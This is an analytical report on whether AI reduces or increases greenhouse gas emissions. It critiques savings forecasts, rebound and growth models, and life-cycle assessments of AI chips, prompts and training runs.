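In *Green and intelligent*, Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) estimate a much larger saving of 3,200–5,400 Mt a year by 2035 from just three sectors: electricity, meat and dairy, and light road vehicles. Their figures include other greenhouse gases, converted into the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect. They work at the London School of Economics and the consultancy Systemiq. They measure the saving against a business-as-usual path based on governments' announced climate pledges.

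Much of the estimate depends on how quickly people adopt cleaner products, which the researchers model in four steps:

1. They rate each product for affordability, attractiveness and accessibility on a five-colour scale from dark red to dark green.
2. They weight the three ratings and combine them into a score. For electricity, affordability counts most.
3. They read the market share that belongs to this score off an S-shaped curve, drawn from the spread of similar technologies in the past.
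4. They repeat the exercise with the better ratings they expect AI to bring, and count the difference in market share as AI's effect.

The result therefore depends heavily on how far the researchers think AI will move a product up the colour scale.

Most of the range comes from food. The lower estimates assume that AI finds proteins with better taste and texture, so that alternatives to meat and dairy reach 18–33% of the market instead of 8–14%. The higher estimates assume a share of 27–50% and that the alternatives' costs fall to match those of the traditional products. At the top of the range, food accounts for 3,000 of the 5,400 Mt.

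Electricity contributes 1,800 Mt, assuming that better forecasting and grid management let solar and wind plants deliver up to 20% more electricity from the same capacity. AI can't increase the amount of wind available. If a 20% gain came entirely from no longer switching plants off when the grid can't take their power, a sixth of their potential output would have to be wasted in the baseline.

The remaining 500–600 Mt comes from vehicles, mostly because people share cars and drive fewer kilometres in total. Rebound seems most likely here, since cheap shared rides could also attract people who now take the bus. Stern and colleagues explicitly exclude rebound, along with any use of AI in high-emission activities such as oil production. They argue that rebound can also be helpful, for example if the energy saved is used to capture carbon. They also argue that their total may be too low because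 it covers only three sectors.

The researchers also estimate that data centres will increase emissions by 400–1,600 Mt. They assume that electricity in 2035 will be as polluting as in 2022, which is probably too pessimistic. Even with the smallest savings and the largest increase in their ranges, rebound would have to wipe out half the savings to cancel the net benefit. The main doubt is whether AI will change diets, power grids and car use as much as they assume. Outsiders can't easily rerun the model with more cautious ratings, because the data are not public.

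### The 5–10% claim by BCG and Google

In November 2023, two Google executives said that AI could mitigate 5–10% of global greenhouse gas emissions (Matias and Brandt, 2023, *Accelerating climate action with AI*). They were presenting a report by Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which BCG says Google commissioned and co-wrote. Joshi found that Google was still using the figure in an April 2025 policy roadmap aimed at the European Union.

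Dannouni, Deutscher and colleagues (2023) took the figure for emissions savings in *Accelerating Climate Action with AI* from a 2021 BCG article, *Reduce Carbon and Costs with the Power of AI*. In that article, Degot, Duranton and colleagues wrote that AI can reduce emissions by 5–10% "in our experience with clients". They multiplied this range by the world's emissions of about 53,000 Mt and got a reduction of 2,600–5,300 Mt "if AI were applied to all emissions".

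The baseline is therefore the world's emissions at the time, with no projection of what would happen without AI. The estimate assumes 100% uptake, and the article doesn't mention rebound. It also gives no date for the 5–10%; the 2030 deadline appeared in the later report.

The article describes two clients, both of which cut their emissions by less than 5%. A steelmaker cut its emissions by 3%, or about 230,000 tonnes a year, and an oil and gas company cut its emissions by 1–1.5%. Degot and colleagues explain that the steelmaker had already optimised its operations, and they calculate that the steel industry could save 5–10%. That estimate may be right, but it is a projection for other companies. Applying the two measured rates to all emissions would give roughly 500–1,600 Mt.

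Dannouni and colleagues support the figure with two other sources. A study by Microsoft and the consultancy PwC estimated a 4% reduction from four sectors. In a survey by Capgemini, another consultancy, companies that had used AI for climate action reported reductions of 11.3–14.3%, depending on the sector. Stern and colleagues object that the Google–BCG and Microsoft–PwC studies weren't peer-reviewed, don't disclose all their methods and come from companies that sell AI. The BCG report also defines AI broadly enough to include advanced statistical analysis, so some of the potential reductions may not need what most people now call AI.

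### Are conditional forecasts exempt from these objections?

The forecasters can reply that they never promised these reductions. The IEA adds the condition "if realised", and Dannouni and colleagues add "if that potential is fully realized". Stern and colleagues say they wanted to establish the size of the potential. IEA authors write in the Italian publication RiEnergia that fears that AI will greatly worsen climate change are overstated, as are hopes that it will solve the problem.

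This is a good defence of the IEA's uptake assumption, because a government deciding whether to open up its electricity data needs to know what wider use of AI could achieve. But the condition covers only uptake. Even with no barriers to uptake, people would respond to lower costs, and rebound would grow in absolute terms along with the savings. A conditional estimate also can't support an unconditional conclusion, and Stern and colleagues come close to drawing one when they write that the reductions "would more than offset" AI's emissions.

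### Two audits of the evidence

Researchers have also criticised the studies behind such claims. *How realistic are claims about the benefits of using digital technologies* (Rasoldier et al., 2022) examines research on how digital technology could reduce emissions in transport, buildings, manufacturing, farming and energy. It finds that most papers explain too little about their scenarios, including why they use a particular baseline, and warns that this may lead to overestimates. The papers also rarely discuss how the proposed technology would fit into a realistic plan for meeting climate targets.

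The paper's worked example, carpooling, shows why the baseline matters. An app that fills an empty car seat saves a car journey if the passenger would otherwise have driven, but almost nothing if they would have taken a train that was running anyway.

Joshi's audit, which is specifically about AI, was commissioned by a group of environmental organisations, and its language is openly hostile to the technology companies. Joshi chose eight prominent sources: two chapters of the IEA's *Energy and AI*, the paper by Stern and colleagues, a comment in *Nature* by a Microsoft scientist, Google's environmental report and three Microsoft publications. Joshi recorded the strongest evidence cited for each of the 154 claims in these sources that an AI application reduces emissions.

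- 26% of the claims cited a published academic paper.
- 29% cited a company's website or report.
- 8% cited news media, institutions, campaign groups or unpublished papers.
- 36% cited nothing.

Some of the IEA's references were very weak. The source for the claim that AI tools can avoid up to 50% of construction waste was the website of a cost-estimating company, which offered no evidence. The source for the claim that AI cut a cruise line's fuel use by 5% was a site with no named authors.

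The percentages describe citations and don't measure how many claims are false. An uncited claim may be correct, and a claim that cites an academic paper may rest on a simulated baseline. Stand.earth's *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (2026) called 74% of the claims "unproven", but that figure covers every claim without a published academic paper, including those backed by institutions. Joshi says that AI may well have climate benefits, and that the audit didn't examine the mathematical models behind the global totals. The audit therefore can't show how much too high the 1,400 Mt figure is.

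Stern and colleagues write that AI would move the three sectors 36% closer to an ambitious reduction path. Joshi misreports this as a forecast of a 36% reduction in global emissions.

### Which kind of AI saves energy and which kind uses it

Joshi also found that 150 of the 154 claims (97%) concern "traditional" AI, such as systems that predict wind output or recognise objects in satellite images. The other four concern general-purpose generative AI such as ChatGPT, and all come from a 2023 Microsoft publication. One of them is that an AI assistant helps programmers write code up to 55% faster, which is a measure of time rather than emissions.

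The 97% figure depends partly on definitions, because Joshi's "traditional" category includes generative systems with a narrow purpose, such as a chatbot trained only on climate reports. The audit therefore shows that general-purpose chatbots hardly feature in the claims, but not that all the savings come from older predictive systems.

The evidence on electricity use supports the same conclusion but consists mainly of projections. Joshi cites scenarios from Schneider Electric in which generative AI uses six to fourteen times as much energy as traditional AI in 2030. The IEA attributes about half of the expected growth in data-centre demand to accelerated servers, the hardware most associated with AI, although these servers don't run only generative models. Technology companies could settle the question, but they don't publish how much of their growth in energy use is due to AI.

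If the division is roughly right, comparing 1,400 Mt of savings with all data-centre emissions treats two separate decisions as one. A building owner can install a heating controller without anyone building a data centre for chatbots. The deduction for computing would be much smaller than 350 Mt for predictive systems alone, so their net benefit is more secure than it appears in the table above. Little saving from general-purpose chatbots has so far been documented to set against their emissions, but that doesn't mean the saving is zero, especially as the sources date from 2023 to 2025 and newer models can do more.

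### What the accounting rules require

Standards for avoided emissions already address most of these problems. ITU-T L.1480, a recommendation by the International Telecommunication Union, covers how digital services affect emissions in other sectors. Assessors compare the use of a service with a reference scenario without it, deduct the service's own footprint, and consider further effects such as rebound. Guidance from the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), an association of companies, also requires a reference scenario. Under this guidance, companies should report avoided emissions separately from their own emissions, so that they can't use one to offset the other.

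*Net Zero Initiative for IT*, from the French consultancy Carbone 4, has more detailed rules for digital services. It asks companies to update baselines regularly, consider low-tech alternatives and prove that the new service replaced something. It favors a yearly analysis of actual results over a forecast for the service's lifetime.

The telecoms company Ericsson uses virtual meetings to explain why it is important to prove that a digital service replaced a physical activity. People attend more meetings when they don't have to travel. If 100 people join online but only 30 would have travelled, the meeting avoided 30 journeys, and an estimate based on 100 is more than three times the correct figure.

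The standards apply to particular services, so a global forecast can't break them, but they are still a useful test.

| Forecast | Baseline | AI's own footprint | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA (2025) | Expected emissions in 2035 | Compared with all data centres | Named but not subtracted |
| Stern and colleagues | Business as usual in 2035 | Compared with all data centres | Excluded |
| Degot and colleagues | World emissions when they wrote | Discussed but not subtracted | Not mentioned |

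The forecasts from the IEA and from Stern and colleagues are reasonably good on baselines and footprint but inadequate on rebound. The BCG figure is inadequate on all three.

A claim that AI reduces net emissions can be correct even if a wrong baseline greatly inflates the estimated reduction. Google's environmental report for 2025 says that a tool for mapping solar potential helped its partners reduce emissions by 6 million tonnes, about 6,000 times the roughly 1,000 tonnes from running it. Joshi points out that this figure includes the full saving from every rooftop panel installed with the tool's help, though many people would presumably have installed panels anyway. If the tool led to only 1% of the installations, it still avoided 60,000 tonnes, or 60 times its operating emissions.

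In other cases, a forecast saving becomes an increase when the assumptions change. France Stratégie, a policy institute attached to the French government, estimated the effect of smart heating systems in 30 million homes (*What contribution can digital technology bring to decarbonisation?*). The systems would save 20 terawatt-hours and 4 Mt of CO2 under optimistic assumptions, but add 2 terawatt-hours and 0.1 Mt under less favourable ones, which take account of the equipment's footprint. The increase is about 67 kilowatt-hours per home, roughly what a device drawing 8 watts uses in a year.

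## Models that add rebound and economic growth

Unlike the best-known forecasts, several newer models account for how people and firms respond to lower costs, or for the economic growth that AI may bring. Most of these models project higher energy use or emissions. How much weight that result deserves depends on how strong a response the modellers assume.

### Energy use in US buildings, factories and freight

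*AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models how US energy use outside data centres changes when AI takes over work or assists with it. It uses Eloundou and colleagues' scores for the share of each occupation's tasks that AI could speed up considerably. The paper assigns every occupation to commercial buildings, industry or commercial transport (which excludes private cars), averages the scores in each sector by employment, and multiplies each average by the sector's energy use. The average score in industry is 24%, so the paper counts 24% of industry's energy as exposed to AI. Across the three sectors, 12.1 of 35.9 quadrillion British thermal units (quads) are exposed (one quad is about 293 terawatt-hours).

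The change in each sector's energy use is then

**change in energy = uptake × exposed energy × [(1 − efficiency gain) × (1 + activity expansion) − 1] + energy for new services**

Uptake ranges from 0 to 1. The efficiency gain is the share by which AI lowers the energy needed per unit of activity. He and colleagues exclude energy for new services from their numerical results because they expect it to matter only over decades.

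Without new services, energy use stays the same when (1 − efficiency gain) × (1 + activity expansion) equals 1. Solving for the expansion gives

break-even expansion = efficiency gain ÷ (1 − efficiency gain)

After a 20% gain, each unit of activity needs 80% as much energy, so activity can grow by 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 25%, before the whole saving is gone. Rebound is the actual expansion divided by the break-even expansion. (He and colleagues call the expansion itself "rebound".)

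For tasks that AI takes over completely, they assume an efficiency gain of 10–55% and an expansion of 30–100%. For tasks where AI assists a worker, they assume a gain of 3–15% and an expansion of 2–20%. They then multiply the expansion by a factor for how strongly demand responds in each sector. The factor is 1.5–2.5 for industry and transport, and 0.3–0.7 for commercial buildings, because cheaper heating hardly makes firms want more floor space.

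The table's last column gives their median results at full uptake, from 10,000 random combinations of these inputs. The percentages follow from the median value of each input.

| Sector | Exposed energy, quads | Efficiency gain | Break-even expansion | Assumed expansion | Implied rebound | Net change, quads (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial buildings | 4.2 | 15% | 18% | 12% | 65% | −0.22 (−0.50 to +0.08) |
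| Industry | 4.5 | 17% | 21% | 55% | 260% | +1.25 (+0.49 to +2.19) |
| Commercial transport | 3.4 | 21% | 27% | 67% | 250% | +1.12 (+0.40 to +2.02) |
| **Total** | **12.1** | | | | | **+2.16 (+0.52 to +4.12)** |

Dividing energy by jobs is crude, since an AI system that drafts emails at a steelworks may have no effect on the furnace. He and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation, weighting each task by how closely it is connected to energy use, from 1 for operating machinery to 0.15 for office work. Exposed energy falls to 8.8 quads, but the total increase barely changes, at 2.22 quads. Almost all the energy that drops out is in commercial buildings, the only sector with a saving.

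The increase of 2.16 quads is more than three times the 0.6 quads (176 terawatt-hours) that US data centres used in 2023. But the estimate assumes that every exposed task uses AI, which may take decades. He and colleagues cite projections that US data centres could use 325–580 terawatt-hours (1.1–2.0 quads) by 2028. The comparison also treats a unit of fuel and a unit of electricity as equal, although a gas power station burns roughly two units of fuel to produce one of electricity.

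AI use today is far from full uptake. Based on how people in each occupation use Anthropic's model Claude, He and colleagues estimate that only 1.39 quads are exposed so far, 1.14 of them in commercial buildings. If the median results per exposed quad also hold for this smaller amount, commercial buildings save 0.06 quads, industry adds 0.05 and transport adds 0.02, so the net change is close to zero.

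### How the assumptions decide the sign

Industry and transport use more energy in over 99% of the random combinations, and commercial buildings use less in 88%. He and colleagues acknowledge that these percentages are not probabilities. At the median inputs, a sector's energy use starts to rise once the demand factor reaches about 0.8. They assume only values above that point for industry and transport, and only values below it for commercial buildings. These assumed ranges therefore largely determine whether each sector's energy use rises or falls.

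Nobody has yet estimated rebound from AI in these sectors, so the inputs come from research on other technologies. Two of the main inputs are Saunders's estimate of 55% rebound in US manufacturing and a long-run rebound of about 32% in road transport. Both are far below the 250–260% that the model implies.

Part of the gap comes from a change of definition. For tasks that AI takes over, He and colleagues model a 55% rebound as a 55% expansion of activity. But after a 40% efficiency gain, which they consider the most likely for such tasks, a 55% rebound is only a 37% expansion. The demand factor then roughly doubles the expansion. For industry, they cite the same work by Saunders and by Brockway and colleagues for both the expansion and the factor, so the model may count the same response twice.

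They also report a stricter version that converts rebound into expansion. It lowers the total to about +1.1 quads but leaves the sign in each sector unchanged, so it still assumes backfire in industry and transport. With the efficiency gains in the table and rebound of 55% in industry and 32% in transport, industry would save about 0.35 quads and transport 0.49. Including commercial buildings, the total saving would be roughly 1.1 quads.

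The response may be stronger than those studies found, because AI saves labour as well as energy. A driverless lorry can make freight much cheaper even if it burns as much diesel as one with a driver. He et al. also apply the expansion only to exposed energy, though a factory that sells more goods needs more of its other energy too.

Even so, the assumed response is large. A 55% expansion in the exposed 24% of industry would raise activity in the whole sector by about 13%. With a price elasticity of demand of 1.5, prices would have to fall by about 8% to produce that increase.

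Harding and Moreno-Cruz (2024), in *Watts and Bots*, use the same exposure scores and find a far smaller increase. Following the economist Daron Acemoglu, they assume that firms profitably use AI for 23% of exposed tasks and save 27% of the labour cost of each. In their model, output rises with productivity in 55 US industries, and energy use rises in proportion to output. The result is an extra 28 petajoules (about 0.03 quads) a year, or 0.03% of US energy use. They also calculate how much generating capacity the country would have to add annually, so the increase may recur each year. If it does, the total after ten years would still be under 0.3 quads, about an eighth of He and colleagues' figure.

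Acemoglu's figures, applied to industry's 24% exposure, imply a fall in the wage bill of only 1.5%, which couldn't reduce prices by 8%. But the figures date from 2024 and are probably too low for today's models.

*Watts and Bots* leaves out efficiency gains, so energy use can't fall in its model. Harding and Moreno-Cruz, whose work Google funded, say that this omission makes their estimate too high. Education accounts for nearly half of the estimated increase because, in their data, it uses 30 times as much energy per dollar of output as the motor trade.

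### Growth caused by AI

The IEA has estimated how AI-driven economic growth would affect global energy demand. It takes its growth figures from the OECD, whose economists describe their model in *AI meets trade*. They start with experiments on how much AI speeds up particular tasks, convert the results into productivity gains for each industry and country, and trace how the gains spread through supply chains and trade. In their central scenario, AI raises the annual growth rate of real income per person by 0.1–0.95 percentage points, depending on the country.

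The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* uses this growth in energy models for each major economy. In these models, AI raises global GDP by 1.3–3.8% in 2035 and energy demand by 0.9–2.6%, or 6–19 exajoules (EJ). The IEA's summary gives 1–4% for energy demand, which is closer to the range for GDP. Energy demand rises less than GDP because the growth is mostly in services and in advanced economies. In those economies, energy use per person has fallen by 15% since the mid-2000s, while GDP per person has risen by a quarter.

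This effect is broader than rebound because it includes growth from AI systems that were not designed to save energy, such as those that draft contracts.

The IEA's savings potential of 13 EJ lies within the range for growth, but the two estimates use different definitions and conditions.

| IEA estimate for 2035 | Amount | As a percentage | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings from known AI applications | 13 EJ | 3% of final energy consumption | Companies and governments overcome the barriers to use |
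| Extra demand from growth | 6–19 EJ | 0.9–2.6% of energy demand | AI raises GDP by 1.3–3.8% |

The 3% is too high for this comparison because it is a share of final consumption, which excludes losses in power stations. The 13 EJ is about 2% of the larger total used for growth. The IEA warns that the estimates differ too much in scope and certainty to add up to a net figure.

The energy savings and the growth effect are probably linked. If companies adopt AI fast enough to save 13 EJ, growth may well be near the top of its range too, in which case combining the full savings with the smallest growth effect would be too optimistic. The link is loose, though, because much of the saving comes from predictive systems in factories and buildings, while much of the growth comes from AI in services.

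Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, extend the calculation to 2100 with DICE, a model of the economy and the climate. They credit AI with saving 3,000 Mt in 2035, which is between the forecasts by the IEA and by Stern and colleagues, and add AI's own footprint and its effect on growth. On the slower of their two paths, AI resembles earlier information technology and income per person grows by about 2.1% a year, compared with 1.8% in 2100 without AI. On the faster path, AI resembles an industrial revolution and growth reaches 4.1%.

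If climate policy stays weak, annual emissions in 2100 are 61,800 Mt without AI, 76,200 Mt on the slower path and 111,100 Mt on the faster one. AI adds 0.1°C to global warming on the slower path and 0.8°C on the faster one. On the slower path, growth adds 12,800 Mt and AI's own footprint adds 9,900 Mt, while AI's savings offset about 8,300 Mt. To cancel its emissions, AI would have to make the whole economy about 28% less carbon-intensive on the slower path and 90% less on the faster one.

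The footprint is the weaker part of this projection. It is 28 times what the IEA expects all data centres to emit in 2035, and the model has no separate energy sector that could switch to clean power. Ye and colleagues still find a net benefit from AI, with climate costs offsetting about a fifth of its economic gains on the slower path and a quarter on the faster one. An optimal carbon price lowers those shares to about 4% and 1%.

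### Driverless cars

In *Help or hindrance?*, Wadud, MacKenzie and Leiby (2016) estimated that automation could cut road transport's energy use by nearly half or nearly double it. Many of the savings need only partial automation, while the largest risks of higher energy use come with full automation. Leiby told Oak Ridge National Laboratory that automation would save energy if travel didn't grow much, but that people might choose to travel faster and further.

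Full automation is riskier largely because it saves people's time as well as fuel. Suppose a trip costs $4 in fuel, $6 in other car expenses and $10 in the driver's time, and the elasticity is 1. A 20% fuel saving alone lowers the cost of the trip by 4%, so people travel about 4% further and fuel use falls by 17%. If the driver can also work or sleep on the way, and this halves the cost of their time, the trip becomes 29% cheaper. People then travel 41% further, which exceeds the break-even expansion of 25%, and fuel use rises by 13%.

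*Driving the Future* (2025), a study from the Saudi research centre KAPSARC, models both kinds of saving. *The Rebound Effect of Autonomous Vehicles on Vehicle Miles Traveled* (2025), a review of 48 studies, concludes that widespread use of autonomous vehicles could greatly increase the distance driven. How people will behave is still uncertain, and researchers have begun to test it by lending households a chauffeur to simulate a self-driving car.

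Automated vehicles can reduce total driving instead of increasing it if people share them. *Automated and Connected Driving* (2024) describes a model of Tel Aviv in which shared automated vehicles replace all other vehicle travel in the metropolitan area. The average number of people in each vehicle rises from 1.1 to 2.1, and the total distance driven falls by 20%. The distance could have fallen by almost half if every journey had stayed the same. Detours to collect passengers and empty trips between passengers probably account for much of the difference. The reduction also depends on people giving up their own cars and being willing to ride with strangers.

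Automating electric cars may increase their total emissions even if people drive no further. *Rebound effects undermine carbon footprint reduction potential of autonomous electric vehicles*, published in Nature Communications, estimates that automation lowers operating emissions by 21.2% on average but can raise manufacturing emissions by up to 40%. Over the car's lifetime, emissions might be 8% higher than for an electric car without automation.

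### Cheaper oil and gas

AI can also make fossil fuels cheaper to extract. The break-even expansion is then practically zero, because cheaper drilling doesn't change the carbon in a barrel of oil. Any extra oil people burn adds to emissions unless it replaces a dirtier fuel.

Kunkel and colleagues don't model how much the expected 10–20% fall in production costs would raise demand, but they cite an analysis that found the digital sector invested four times as much in oil and gas as in renewable and nuclear energy in 2022.

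As a rough estimate, if production costs are half of the price users pay, producers pass on the whole saving, and the price elasticity is 0.3, prices would fall by 5–10% and consumption would rise by about 1.5–3%. Oil and gas cause over half of the roughly 35,000 Mt of CO2 that the world emits from fuel each year, so emissions would rise by about 300–600 Mt a year. That is about as much as, or more than, the IEA expects all data centres to emit in 2035. The increase would be smaller if producers kept the saving as profit, if exporting countries limited output to support prices, or if the extra gas replaced coal.

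## Life-cycle assessments of AI systems

Life-cycle assessments can provide the estimate of AI's own footprint needed to calculate its net benefit. In published assessments, the estimated footprint of a short text prompt is very small. Estimates are much higher and less certain for video, models that reason step by step, and agents (systems that carry out a task through many model calls).

### How an assessment works

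The international standards for life-cycle assessment divide the work into four steps, which *Understanding the Environmental Impact of Generative AI Services* applies to an image generator:

1. Assessors decide what the study is for and choose a *functional unit*, the thing whose impacts they will add up.
2. They list what one unit requires, such as electricity, chips and network equipment.
3. They multiply each item by its impact, for example the grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour (kWh), and add up the results.
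4. They check how far the conclusions depend on the assumptions.

The functional unit can be one prompt, one trained model, one chip or a whole service for a year. Results for different units are hard to compare because many environmental impacts are shared. One chip processes a huge number of prompts, and one training run serves everyone who later uses the model.

*Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025) spreads the emissions from making Google's AI chips over six years of use. Making one TPU v6e chip, with its share of the server and the building, emits 692 kg of CO2 equivalent, or about 13 grams for each hour of its life. If Google replaced the chip after three years, the hourly figure would nearly double. Google's corporate emissions report instead counts the whole amount in the year of purchase. A fast-growing company therefore reports a larger share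 of emissions from hardware than a life-cycle assessment would show.

### From training runs to single prompts

Early assessments mostly dealt with training. The best known concerns BLOOM, an open language model that researchers trained in France in 2022. *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) lists 433 MWh and about 25 tonnes of CO2e for BLOOM's training, and 1,287 MWh and 502 tonnes for that of GPT-3, a model of almost the same size. Training BLOOM took a third of the electricity but produced only a twentieth of the emissions, because generating its electricity emitted 57 grams of CO2e per kWh, compared with 429 grams for GPT-3's. On GPT-3's grid, BLOOM's training would have emitted about 186 tonnes.

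The BLOOM researchers also measured the energy the model used to answer prompts, which was about 4 watt-hours (Wh) per prompt. This figure is now mainly of historical interest because their server handled prompts one at a time, whereas commercial providers process many together, which takes much less energy per prompt.

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured the machines that serve Google's Gemini assistant. They recorded the power these machines drew, added the overhead of the data centre and divided by the number of prompts. In May 2025, the median text prompt took 0.24 Wh, about as much as nine seconds of television:

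- 0.14 Wh for the AI chips
- 0.06 Wh for the processors and memory of the host computers
- 0.02 Wh for idle machines kept ready for busy periods
- 0.02 Wh for cooling and other overhead.

Counting only the energy used by the chips, and only in the most efficient data centres, as a typical benchmark does, would have given a result of 0.10 Wh. The median prompt also caused 0.03 grams of CO2e emissions and used 0.26 millilitres of water.

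Other large providers give similar energy figures. Sam Altman of OpenAI put the average ChatGPT prompt at 0.34 Wh without explaining the method, and Microsoft Research reported a median of 0.31 Wh. The IEA estimates that energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, so the 2025 figures are probably too high for the same kind of prompt today.

Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports that a 400-token reply (about 300 words) from its Large 2 model causes 1.14 grams of CO2e emissions and uses 45 millilitres of water. These figures are 38 times Google's for emissions and about 170 times Google's for water.

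Some of the gap comes from differences in accounting. Mistral uses the average emissions of the local grid, while Google deducts the clean power it buys. If Google also used the local-grid average, its median prompt would emit about 0.09 grams, which narrows the gap to roughly twelvefold. For water, Google counts only what cools its data centres, while Mistral's figure extends further up the supply chain and probably includes water that evaporates at power stations. Longer replies, a larger model or less efficient machines could explain the rest, but the published figures don't show how much each contributes.

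Mistral also reports a total of 20,400 tonnes of CO2e and 281,000 cubic metres of water for Large 2. It describes this as the footprint of training the model "after 18 months of usage", so it is unclear whether the total includes use. ITPro's *Mistral's new sustainability tracker tool* reports that the total does include use.

The difference matters when adding training to the footprint of a reply. If the whole total came from training and the model produced 10 billion replies in its lifetime, training would add 2 grams to each, more than generating the reply does. With 100 billion replies, it would add 0.2 grams. Mistral recommends that companies calculate the share of a model's total impact that comes from use, but treats publishing the result as optional.

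The table compares what four assessments include.

| | Google: one prompt | Mistral: one reply or model | Google: one AI chip | NVIDIA: one graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No | In the model's total, not in the reply | Yes, as electricity the chip uses | No |
| Manufacture | Emissions only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Idle machines | Yes | Not itemised | Yes | No |
| Cooling | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
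| Water used at power stations | No | Not itemised | No | No |
| Disposal | Not itemised | Not itemised | Yes | No |

None of the four includes users' phones and computers, which can be a large omission. *Understanding the Environmental Impact of Generative AI Services* covers a year of the Stable Diffusion website, during which people generated 150 million pictures. The service caused 463 tonnes of CO2e, or about 3 grams per picture. Users' devices and the networks together accounted for 45% of these emissions and over 85% of the metal depletion.

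### Making the chips

Schneider and colleagues assessed five generations and versions of Google's AI chips. Manufacture, transport and a share of the building caused between 386 and 1,101 kg of CO2e per chip. Electricity over six years caused between about 3,100 and 11,500 kg, based on local grids, so hardware accounted for about a tenth of lifetime emissions.

Between Google's TPU v4i of 2020 and its TPU v6e of 2024, emissions per calculation fell by two-thirds, while the emissions from producing each chip rose by about 80%. Total emissions depend on how many chips Google installs, which the assessment doesn't cover.

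The graphics cards used for most other AI show a similar trend. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026) estimates manufacturing emissions for NVIDIA's professional cards from processor size and memory capacity, plus a fixed amount for everything else. The estimates rise from around 50 kg of CO2e per card in 2013 to around 200 kg for recent models.

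For the widely used H100, Morand and colleagues calculate 225 kg, while NVIDIA's figures imply 164 kg. The estimates for individual components differ more, proportionally, than the totals. Morand and colleagues attribute 176 kg to memory and 16 kg to the processor, whereas NVIDIA's figures are 68 kg and 42 kg. For this reason, Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI*, the consultancy's account of the Mistral study it carried out, calls on chip companies such as NVIDIA to publish more data.

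Morand and colleagues also estimate that making the AI cards NVIDIA sold in the year to September 2024 emitted about 700,000 tonnes of CO2e, with a range of 430,000 to 1.07 million. This is about 0.4% of the 180 million tonnes emitted each year from data centres' electricity use. The estimate excludes servers and buildings, and sales have since grown.

Manufacturing the hardware matters more for other kinds of environmental damage than for climate change. In *More than Carbon*, Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025) took apart an NVIDIA A100 card, analysed which elements it contained and calculated 16 kinds of environmental impact from training GPT-4. Electricity use caused 96% of the climate impact, but manufacture caused 94% of the toxicity to humans and 81% of the nutrient pollution in fresh water. Their estimate of GPT-4's training time comes from a leak, but an error in that estimate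 should hardly change the percentages, because a longer training run increases both the electricity used and the share of the card's manufacture assigned to the model.

Cleaner electricity would therefore reduce most of the climate impact but little of the toxic pollution. Better cooling has similar limits. In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), an assessment of work on the Moshi model, switching to a more or less efficient data centre changed the estimated impacts by about 8–12%, except for the depletion of minerals and metals, which changed by less than 1%.

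### How clean-power contracts change the result

Companies can calculate emissions from electricity in two standard ways. The *location-based* method uses the average emissions of the local grid. The *market-based* method credits a company for the clean power it has contracted to buy. Schneider and colleagues add a stricter market-based method that credits only clean power produced on the same grid and in the same hour as the company uses electricity. The table shows the results for one TPU v6e chip, using Google's emissions data for 2023.

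| Method | Grams of CO2e per kWh | Emissions from electricity over six years | Hardware's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local grid | 366 | 5,759 kg | 11% |
| Clean power matched by hour | 212 | 3,305 kg | 17% |
| Clean power matched by year | 135 | 2,141 kg | 24% |

The chip uses the same electricity in all three rows. Under yearly matching, a company can set solar power from a summer afternoon against electricity it used on a winter night. The United States and Canada count as a single market, so the solar farm can be thousands of kilometres away.

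Carbone 4 argues that the current rules on green electricity do little to speed up decarbonisation. Google defends its purchases by saying that it usually signs long-term contracts and requires them to bring additional clean power. This is a reasonable defence if a wind farm could not have been funded without the contract. If it would have been built anyway, the contract lowers Google's reported emissions without changing total emissions.

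### How a median hides heavy use

Google reports the median electricity use per prompt because a few very demanding prompts would pull up the average. The median is a sensible measure of what a typical prompt uses, but it can be far below the average, which is the figure needed to calculate total electricity use from the number of prompts.

Google's median is also unusual. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini, ranked the models, and took the average of the one that served the middle prompt. Here is an invented example with 100 prompts and three models:

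| Model | Prompts | Wh per prompt | Total Wh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 | 0.2 | 12 |
| Medium | 30 | 0.6 | 18 |
| Large | 10 | 4.5 | 45 |
| **All** | **100** | **0.75 on average** | **75** |

The small model serves the middle prompt, so the median is 0.2 Wh per prompt. Multiplying the median by 100 prompts gives 20 Wh, which leaves out 73% of the electricity used. Halving the small model's energy use would halve the median but reduce the total by only 8%. The 33-fold fall in median energy per prompt that Google reports for the year to May 2025 may therefore overstate the fall in the average.

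Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled the electricity used by AI at Australian universities. The most demanding 10% of requests take about 60% of the electricity, and one visible prompt can trigger several model calls that the user never sees. Multiplying the energy figure for a typical query by the number of visible prompts therefore misses about 70% of the electricity at today's level of use, and 93% in a 2030 scenario with much heavier use.

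These modelled estimates have wide margins, but the corrected total is small. A university with 20,000 students uses about 17 MWh a year for AI (range 3 to 47 MWh), or less than 1 kWh per student. In the 2030 scenario, the average rises to 287 MWh, or about 14 kWh per student.

### Reasoning, video and agents

*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the energy use of 46 models on two generations of NVIDIA chips. A language model's energy use varied by up to 25 times depending on the type of task, and generating a video sometimes took over 100 times as much energy as generating an image. Energy use also varied three- to fivefold depending on how fully the chips were used, so the same model can have quite different footprints in a busy data centre and a quiet one.

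Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each extra token takes energy. In tests for the German public sector, *MÖVE* (2026) found that reasoning models used between 1.7 and 14.3 times as much energy as other models of similar size, with the smallest difference between the largest models. Size alone is a poor predictor of energy use, as *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) also found.

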